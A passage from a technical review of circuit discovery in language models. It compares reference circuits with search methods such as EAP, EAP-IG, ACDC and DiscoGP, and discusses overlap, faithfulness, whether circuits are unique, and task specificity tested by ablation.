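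This can happen because overlap gives every component equal weight, while a model may depend heavily on a few. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG circuits for subject-verb agreement with a circuit built by patching each edge individually. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped more with the patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was far less faithful. They think this is because the EAP circuit lacked a single edge, from the input to the first MLP block. A similar gap may explain the 0% on IOI, where the hand-found circuit consists only of attention heads. A circuit could contain nearly all those heads and still lack the MLP connections they depend on.

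Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits across tasks, reasoning that if a model solves two tasks in the same way, each circuit should work on the other's task. For each of the nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, measured its overlap with the others, and ran it on the other tasks. Overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness (0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges). But much of this correlation comes from the easy cases, in which circuits share almost nothing and fail on each other's tasks, or share a great deal and succeed.

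Intermediate overlaps were much less informative. The circuits for naming a given capital's country and for naming a given thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. A symmetric measure can't predict both results because it gives one number for the pair. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it on other tasks. Hanna and colleagues tried recall, which does depend on direction, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as the category and Greater-Than circuits. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

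Overlap can show that a circuit is missing parts even when its faithfulness is high. For example, the simpler IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues tested was more faithful than the full 26 heads, but its lower recall against those heads would show that parts were missing. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap could measure completeness if the reference circuit is itself complete, which the IOI circuit is not. Some newer work doesn't use reference circuits. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, evaluates its search method with the benchmark scores CPR and CMD.

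### How the references themselves score

Researchers can check a reference circuit by testing it as if it were new. Geng and colleagues did this alongside circuits of exactly the same size found by four search methods, with up to 30 different circuits per method and task. They used resample ablation and 100 prompts that the searches had not used. They measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, except on Greater-Than, where they counted any valid year as correct. Edge-SP is Subnetwork Probing applied to edges, and the Acronym task is to predict the letters of an acronym.

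| Task | Reference | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-Than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Acronym | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |
| Docstring | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |

The docstring reference matched the model only about a third of the time, and three of the four methods did better on average. They led by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points, which is too little on 100 prompts to show that their circuits are better. The reference's weakness is much clearer, because Conmy and colleagues found it too. In their test, the model's logit difference on the docstring task averaged 0.48 and the reference's −1.6, so the reference usually favoured a wrong variable name. An ACDC circuit that closely resembled the reference did about as badly, at −1.7. Yet ACDC had its best area under the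 ROC curve, 0.98, on this task, which means it agreed most closely with a reference that could not do the task under the ablation used to test it.

The ablation method explains part of this failure. Miller and colleagues found that the docstring circuit did much better when they set the other edges to average values instead of values from another prompt. The circuit's edges may carry enough information to pick the right variable name, but not enough to outweigh names from another prompt.

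The reference circuits for ten InterpBench models scored between 97.3% and 100%. Some may have scored below 100% because training replaced one component outside the circuit at a time, whereas this test replaces all of them at once. EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average score than the reference on nine models and tied on the tenth. These higher scores do not show that the references are wrong, because Gupta and colleagues trained the models to use the reference circuits. A circuit can reproduce a model's answers better than the reference does while describing less accurately how the model produces them.

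### Which circuit a mismatch counts against

A mismatch is evidence against one of the circuits only if a researcher has tested both on the same graph, with the same ablation and prompts, and at a similar size. Size matters because a strict threshold drops weak edges that a looser one would keep. For example, ACDC's 34-edge docstring circuit lacked a supporting head that Heimersheim and Janiak had included, but the head appeared when Conmy and colleagues allowed a larger circuit.

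The researcher can then test the parts where the two circuits differ. If adding an edge found only in the reference brings the new circuit's output closer to the model's, the mismatch counts against the new circuit. When ACDC optimised the logit difference, it never found the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, because those heads lower that difference. Wang and colleagues had already shown that the heads affect the output, so ACDC's circuits were incomplete.

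If removing an edge that appears only in the reference circuit makes no difference, the mismatch counts against the reference, unless the edge is a backup that matters only when something else fails. ACDC correctly left out two heads in the original docstring circuit that were irrelevant to the test prompts. It also included a head missing from that circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak later added because it improved performance.

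Without such tests, how much a mismatch matters depends on where the reference came from. If the ablation matches, a compiled or trained-in circuit is a better guide to the mechanism than the new circuit, even if the new one scores higher. The IOI reference is reliable about its main types of head, but less so about individual edges. The docstring reference is too weak under resampling for agreement or disagreement with it to mean much. If both circuits are faithful and neither has a part that fails these tests, both may be right, because a model can contain several circuits for the same task.

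## Repeating the search to see whether the circuit is unique

A search returns one circuit each time it runs, so a single run can't show whether other circuits would have done as well. A researcher can check by repeating the search with a new random seed, a new sample of prompts, or reworded prompts. The task stays the same in each case, so if only one circuit does the task, the search should return it each time.

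A repeated search may return a different circuit for three reasons. The search may be noisy and include some edges by chance. The model may contain several sets of edges that can each do the task. Or the model may use a different mechanism for the new prompts. All three lower the overlap between the circuits, so they can't be distinguished by overlap alone. A transfer test helps by running each circuit on the prompts used to find the other. If a circuit fails on another version of the task, it doesn't explain the whole task.

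### New samples of the same prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits change when the data change. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. In their main test, they reran the search 100 times, each time on a new set of prompts drawn at random from a data set, allowing repeats. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.56.

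The instability starts with the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge on every prompt to measure its exact effect. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used EAP to estimate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit depending on which prompts are in the sample.

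However, many of these circuits matched the model poorly. The circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts on average. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings in one of the Llama models, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. In circuits that small, changing a single edge also lowers the overlap considerably. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71. The results show that EAP-IG is unreliable at these sizes, but they are weaker evidence about whether faithful circuits would vary as much.

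Changing the settings changed the circuit even more than changing the sample did. On Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. One version summed each edge's scores over the prompts and replaced activations with averages, while the other took the median score and replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the replacement value partly defines the task.

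A better estimate of each edge's effect should reduce the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which changes one step of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps and record the activation a and the gradient g at each step. They then score the edge differently:

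EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × average of g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 5, and from 1 to 10 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The activation raises the metric by 5 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 5, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 2.5 and gives 25, because it counts the second step's change even though that change had no effect on the metric.

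Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, CEAP's scoring rule ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG's can rank them incorrectly. They tested both methods on four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. Part of the instability therefore comes from how the effects are estimated, and better methods can remove that part.

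### New wordings

Wu and colleagues compared circuits separately for each sentence template, because they found that templates affect the result far more than samples do. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and circuits in a small Pythia model, also depended strongly on the template.

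People can word a task in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that any circuit can cover all of them. In the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they call finding such a circuit "impossible". In the full paper, they write only that it "may be challenging" in the abstract, but call it "infeasible" in the introduction. The mildest wording fits the evidence best, because two circuits with different edges may still work on each other's prompts.

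Méloux and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they paraphrased the prompts, the average overlap was 0.80, higher than with resampled data. The results probably differ because Méloux and colleagues averaged each edge's score over a data set, whereas Wu and colleagues looked at single prompts. An average over many wordings can stay stable even if each wording uses different edges. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, so their average leaves out the task on which Wu and colleagues found the two groups.

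Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how well averaging can hide a difference. They mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and ran EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box (a key in D and a rose in C, for example) and then has to name the object in one of them. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges. These are their normalised faithfulness scores:

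| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did each task at least as well as the separate circuit for that task. It was mostly a combination of those two circuits: 15% of its edges appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

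Rai and colleagues then asked whether the same thing happens within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the subject matter or the complexity, and found a circuit for each variant. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they ran each circuit on the other variant's prompts. They counted a circuit as failing when it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

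| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. A failure by this definition can also be small, but some were large. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

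Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of different mechanisms. When transfer works one way, one circuit may contain the other's mechanism plus something more, as a circuit for adding three numbers might contain what the model needs for adding two. Overlap would not have shown which pairs transferred, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

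A researcher who suspects a mixture can sort the prompts before searching. Rai and colleagues group prompts by which edges score highly on each one, then find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, this grouping largely separated the variants, and at least 87% of prompts were in a group dominated by one variant. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method detects only the clearest differences.

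### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

The reruns so far leave the search to wander by itself. Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead pushed it away from circuits it had already found. They started from DiscoGP, which learns for each edge e a probability p(e) of keeping it, and added one more penalty to its training objective:

overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) × Σ p(e), summed over the edges in earlier circuits

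The search can still reuse an old edge, but only if the edge helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

With this method, Chen and colleagues found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of 2,351 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark sets, pairs of circuits found the same way overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

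The 4.1% overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges (3.56% × 3.97% of roughly 32,500). The actual circuits share 96, which is more than seven standard deviations higher. The search therefore kept reusing certain edges even though it was penalized for each one. Still, 4.1% is very low. Hanna and colleagues often found overlaps of 5% to 15% between GPT-2 small circuits for entirely different tasks.

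This overlap is also lower than a typical rerun would give. Without the penalty, the IOI circuits found with two random seeds overlapped by 18.5%, and both were 100% accurate. In a longer series of runs with the penalty, the first two circuits overlapped by 13%.

The longer series consisted of 20 runs with the penalty and 20 without:

| | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in any circuit | Shared |
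|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds only | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 | 0.30% |
| With overlap penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 | 0.15% |

These percentages exaggerate how much the circuits differ. Each extra run can only shrink the set of edges that all circuits share and enlarge the set that any circuit uses, so the ratio falls as runs accumulate. The first two circuits in the top row are the pair with 18.5% overlap, and counting every circuit in that series lowers the figure to 0.30%. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all, and together they would cover about 15,000 edges, more than twice as many as the real circuits cover.

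Overlap also depends on whether we count edges or nodes. Circuits A and B have a node overlap of 64%. That isn't high either, because the circuits use 68% and 73% of all nodes, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. The circuits mostly contain the same components but connect them differently.

### Different edges for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar variety of edges but drew a different conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies five Pythia models on the copying task described earlier. They found 75 circuits by searching each model with three independent samples of prompts for each of five sets of words (four frequency bands and a mixed control). The copying rule is the same throughout.

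The circuits are only weak evidence that the models treat rare and common words differently, because they varied far more between samples than between frequency bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.39, compared with 0.37 for two from different bands. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more in every model, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger.

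Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found for only one band do anything special for it. They began with a core of the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

This figure was 81% in the smallest model and 93% to 97% in the rest. It would be near zero if the edges served only their own band. In the largest model, a band's own edges added 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others, while the same number of random edges added 1 point. Few of the bands' own edges recurred across samples, and only 1% appeared in all three searches for their band.

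The strict core, which contains only the edges found in all five conditions, recovers just 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy and does worst in the largest model. Including every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore have much in common, but counting only edges found in all five conditions misses most of it.

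An experiment that doesn't rely on circuits supports the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the output then switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The models seem to represent the word to be copied in the same way whether it is rare or common.

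In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% when transferred to more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller circuits. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the asymmetry in transfer reversed.

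A test that finds no separate mechanisms is informative only if it can detect them when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a task that a model has to solve in two ways. A cue at the start of each prompt indicates whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten small transformers they trained learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, while removing MLP blocks from the same layers did the reverse.

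They then ran their usual searches and tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. They were only 58% accurate on each other's prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Transfer efficiency was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

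The control shows that the method can detect a clean division between attention heads and MLP blocks, but a real model may divide its work less neatly. The smallest advantage the transfer test can reliably detect is about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, so if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the test would treat the two uses as one.

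### Whether the two papers conflict

Both papers find that very different sets of edges can do the same task. They disagree about what those sets are. Chen and colleagues regard them as distinct mechanisms that coexist in the model, while Bayat Makou and colleagues regard them as different samples of one mechanism. Their methods differ in ways that matter here:

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
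|---|---|---|
| Search | DiscoGP with an overlap penalty | ACDC |
| Values outside the circuit | Zeros | From a corrupted prompt |
| What the search preserves | The right answer over one wrong answer | The probabilities of all next words |
| What changes between runs | Seed and penalty | Prompts and word frequency |

The third row explains much of the difference in overlap. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with both objectives. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.064 when the circuit only had to favour the right name, and 0.340 when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. Many circuits can put Mary ahead of John, but fewer can also reproduce the probabilities of every other word. Chen and colleagues consider the stability under the second objective an illusion, because the extra edges serve the general output rather than the task. One could equally argue that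 choosing between two names is too easy a test to determine how the model does the task.

Zero ablation probably lowers the overlap between circuits as well. ACDC tests the heads within each layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary, so Chen and colleagues shuffled the order and reran the search. When ablated edges took their values from corrupted prompts, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. With zeros, 302 of 6,951 did. The circuits were also about six times larger with zeros, so the ablation may not account for the whole drop.

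The circuits that Chen and colleagues found share more of a mechanism than their overlap suggests. When they reduced the edges common to several IOI circuits to 11 and set everything else to zero, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. They then cut the 11 edges to a circuit of three. They say this core isn't essential, because searches restricted to one order of the names found accurate circuits without those three edges. But the core looks like the IOI counterpart of the edges that the Pythia circuits share.

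The complements of circuits A and B are also evidence against two independent mechanisms. With circuit A removed, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges were still in place. If B were a separate pathway, like Q in the earlier toy model, it should have kept the model working. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the rest of the damaged model outweighed B's effect on the output.

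A more direct test would remove only the edges that A has and B lacks, and then do the reverse. If the model keeps working in both cases, neither set of edges is necessary. Comparing the activations at the nodes that A and B share would then show whether the two circuits compute the same thing by different routes. Until someone has done this, the two papers together support only the conclusion that the list of edges is not unique, though the mechanism may be. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results show that the searches are noisy and the circuits interchangeable, but do not settle whether the model itself contains several independent pathways.

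### Why many circuits might fit

The best evidence that circuits can be non-unique in principle comes from networks small enough to search completely. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions in 2025 and listed every possible explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network. No amount of extra data would help to choose among them, so this problem differs from the noise in EAP-IG scores. In their later paper, Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with non-uniqueness but do not prove it.

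Chen and colleagues make a theoretical argument about large models by counting possible circuits. Suppose a circuit's effect on the output is the sum of fixed contributions from its edges. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges from 20. If the sums can take only 1,000 distinguishable values, about 185 circuits share each value on average, and some of those will have few edges in common.

For a real model, the argument needs three assumptions:

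- Edges contribute to the residual stream by simple addition, which ignores the normalisation steps in a transformer.
- The effect of a set of edges on the output is approximately linear, so no edge's contribution depends on which others are present.
- The model's top answer leads by some margin, and a circuit's logits stay within half that margin of the model's.

The second assumption is doubtful for a circuit that leaves out 96% of the edges, because a linear approximation normally holds only for small changes. The third assumption already includes much of what one would want to prove. Counting can show that two circuits have nearly the same effect, but not that either behaves like the model.

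The counting step also needs far more circuits than distinguishable outputs. The number of distinguishable outputs is at most

K = (⌈2sB / δ⌉ + 1)^D

where s is the number of edges in a circuit, B the largest contribution of any edge, δ the tolerance, and D the number of prompts times the number of logits measured on each. The proof guarantees two circuits with low overlap only if the number of possible circuits divided by K is greater than the number of circuits that overlap heavily with any given one.

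GPT-2 small doesn't meet this condition on a data set of ordinary size. The simplified graph in the proof gives it 156 edges, so at most 2^156 circuits. K at least doubles with each prompt, so the guarantee no longer holds by 156 prompts. The full graph has about 32,500 edges, but if all 50,257 of the model's logits count, a single prompt is too many. The argument could still work if the real outputs vary in far fewer ways than this bound allows, but Chen and colleagues do not show that they do. Their main theorem assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with matching effects exist. The case for non-uniqueness in language models therefore depends on the circuits themselves.

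### What to do with several circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest rerunning the search on at least 100 resampled data sets and calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. They offer the number as a starting point for discussion. By that standard, the average EAP-IG circuit in their study fails, and so do nearly all the Pythia circuits, although the latter transfer well. Overlap is easier to interpret next to the results of a transfer test:

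| Overlap | Transfer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both ways | The search is stable on these prompts |
| Low | Both ways | Many of the edges are interchangeable or accidental |
| High or low | One way | One circuit contains most of what the other needs, and more |
| High or low | Neither way | The two sets of prompts rely at least partly on different mechanisms |

In the second case, a researcher can publish how often each edge appeared instead of presenting a single circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that most of them select. In their experiments, combining the three samples this way raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The vote should include only searches whose circuits transfer to each other's prompts. Otherwise it may drop a mechanism that the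 model uses on only a minority of the prompts, or merge two mechanisms into one circuit, as the search on mixed addition and entity-binding prompts did.

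## Testing whether a circuit is specific to its task

Even if repeated searches find the same circuit, every task may need it. To rule this out, a researcher has to check what the circuit does on other tasks. This tests the circuit's modularity, a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Structure and function

A group of components is structurally modular if its components are densely linked to each other and have few links to the rest of the network. It is functionally modular if removing it reduces performance on one task but not on others.

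The standard measure of structural modularity is Q, which Newman and Girvan defined in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It is the share of edges that fall inside groups, minus the share one would expect if every node kept its number of edges but connected at random. *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) gives it in edge counts:

Q = Σ [E_in / E − ((2 × E_in + E_out) / (2 × E))²]

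The sum runs over the groups. E is the number of edges in the network, E_in the number inside a group, and E_out the number that leave it. The squared term is the chance that both ends of a randomly placed edge land in the group.

Suppose a network has 20 edges and two groups, with 9 edges inside each group and 2 between them. Each group contributes 9/20 − (20/40)², or 0.2, so Q is 0.4. With 5 edges inside each group and 10 between them, each contributes 5/20 − (20/40)², and Q is 0. Two equal groups can't score above 0.5, because the limit for k equal groups is 1 − 1/k. Newman and Girvan warn that algorithms for finding groups return some division even in a random network, so a positive Q means little until it is compared with the Q the same algorithm finds in randomised networks.

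The modularity score Q is not much use on an ordinary transformer graph. Nearly every component has an edge to every later one, so dividing the graph into a circuit and its complement gives a Q of about zero for almost any circuit. A researcher would first have to weight the edges by how much they matter.

Structural modularity does not imply functional modularity, nor the reverse. A densely linked group of components may carry out a step that every task needs, so removing it would harm every task. In experiments on networks made of sparsely connected sub-networks, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that a network could have moderately high structural modularity but almost no functional modularity. Only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured that they specialised. Conversely, a few hundred neurons that respond only to arithmetic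 could be spread across many layers and linked to everything after them, and removing them would still harm only arithmetic.

A circuit can be faithful without being a module in either sense, because a faithfulness score doesn't measure how strongly the circuit's components connect to the rest of the intact model or how many other tasks they contribute to.

### Removing each circuit and testing every task

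To test for functional modularity, the researcher finds a circuit for each of several tasks with the same search method, removes the circuits one at a time, and measures accuracy on every task after each removal. The results go in a table like this one, which uses invented numbers. Each cell shows how many percentage points a task's accuracy drops when one circuit is removed.

| Circuit removed | Loss on addition | Loss on verb agreement | Loss on capital cities |
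|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Verb agreement | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Capital cities | 60 | 55 | 65 |

Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, summarise each column with the specificity gap:

gap = loss without the task's own circuit − average loss without each other task's circuit

For addition, the gap is 70 − (10 + 60) / 2, or 35 points. It is 30 points for verb agreement and 50 for capital cities.

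The capital cities task has the largest gap, but its circuit is the least specific of the three, since removing it lowers the score on every task by at least 55 points. The gap doesn't reflect this because it compares the effects of removing different circuits on one task, and removing either of the other two happens to do little harm to capital cities. The lack of specificity is visible only in the circuit's row of the table, which shows how removing it affects each task. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table as well as the gaps.

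Removing the addition circuit harms addition but spares verb agreement, and removing the agreement circuit does the reverse. This pattern is a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists also look for in patients with brain damage. The first result alone would be weak evidence that the circuit is specific to addition, because addition might simply be the more fragile task and suffer from any damage. The second result rules that out by showing that addition survives the removal of the agreement circuit. Addition and capital cities show only a single dissociation, since removing the addition circuit spares capital cities but removing the capital-cities circuit ruins both tasks.

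The gap also depends on the choice of tasks. A circuit for arithmetic in general would have a gap near zero if the comparison tasks were subtraction and multiplication, but would look highly specific if they were verb agreement and capital cities. Like necessity, the gap will also be small for any circuit if the intact model is already close to chance, or if every removal reduces it to chance.

### Whole components and single neurons

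Li and Subramani ran this test on two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and, separately, circuits of single neurons inside the MLP blocks. As before, a task's circuit consists of the components or neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts.

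They also measured reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt's component circuit has 70 members, so a reuse of 88.6% means about 62 of them, on average, recur across the task.

| Units | Search | Median reuse | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
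| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits are consistent but not specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage as removing the task's own. The necessity scores could not have shown this, because they subtract the damage from removing a capacity-matched control. That control is drawn from outside the circuit, so it excludes any components the tasks share.

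The average RelP gap comes mostly from the two Gemma models, where it was 13 to 14 points. In the other three models, it was between −1 and 1.

The contents of the circuits partly explain the EAP-IG result. Depending on the task, the circuit for a single prompt contained an average of 17 to 28 of the 28 MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B, 30 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen3 4B, and at least 20 of the 26 in the Gemma models. In Gemma, the circuits for IOI and true-or-false logic were identical, so removing either one necessarily did the same damage. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at nearly any task, which would leave the gap close to zero. Results from much smaller circuits partly support this explanation. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models, but at 5% and above the gaps had mostly disappeared.

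Circuit overlap also seemed to depend more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while two random tenths of a model would have an IoU of about 0.05. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23.

Neuron circuits show the opposite pattern. They are specific to their tasks, with little overlap between tasks outside the two ARC sets, but they hardly recur from prompt to prompt. Their reuse stayed far below the component level at every circuit size from 1% to 30%. Removing the few neurons that do recur still reduced accuracy on the task more than removing the control did, by about half of the task's accuracy. Larger neuron circuits were less specific, and with the top 30% of neurons, the gaps fell to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP.

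IOI is the exception, as removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This may be because these circuits include no attention heads, which GPT-2 small uses to move the names between token positions.

A follow-up on Gemma 2 2B suggests another reason. Li and Subramani used sparse features, the learned directions described earlier, as the units. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts again did not change accuracy, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. On the other measures, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits but needed about a tenth as many units. The gap was 28.3% of the intact accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7% for neuron circuits.

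### Shared and task-only parts

A component circuit could fail the specificity test and still contain a part that is specific to its task. Li and Subramani looked for such a part by splitting each pair of component circuits into a shared core, the components found only in circuit A, and the components found only in circuit B. They used the strictest version of each circuit, with only the components that appeared for every prompt.

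Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the task-only parts harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. For IOI, true-or-false logic and the colour question, removing them did little more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. Li and Subramani suspect that these parts are either noise from the search or components that help with the task but can't support it alone.

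By contrast, removing the parts found only in the addition circuit destroyed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Removing parts of a module should produce this kind of asymmetry, and the result shows that the test can detect it.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a common pattern in heads that have no role on a given prompt. Another attended to the key tokens in each problem, such as the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in IOI. The third split its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. None of these behaviours is specific to one task, but at least the second head appears to be useful for several. Li and Subramani did not work out what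 the 14 MLP blocks do.

### Formal and functional language skills

Language may be a more definite candidate for a clean module than unrelated tasks such as addition and IOI. Neuroscientists have found a set of brain regions that respond to language but not to arithmetic, music or reasoning about other people's beliefs. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*) asked whether language models have a similar division between formal and functional skills. Formal skills are needed to get the form of language right, such as making verbs agree or forming the plural of a made-up word. Functional skills are needed to do something with language, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box.

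One study took five formal language tasks and five functional ones, and used EAP-IG on five models of two to eight billion parameters to find the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness of at least 85%. If formal language had its own module, the formal circuits should have overlapped strongly with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. The median edge overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional circuits, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. The formal circuits are therefore almost as different from each other as they are from the functional ones.

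The functional tasks were phrased in English, so some of the overlap between their circuits and the formal ones might have come from processing the question. To check, Hanna and colleagues added bare arithmetic and repeating a random token, two tasks without any language. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, hardly less than the circuits for the tasks phrased in English.

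Running each circuit on the other tasks gave a clearer division:

| Circuit and task | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.14 |
| One of each, in the two directions | 0.01 and 0.05 |

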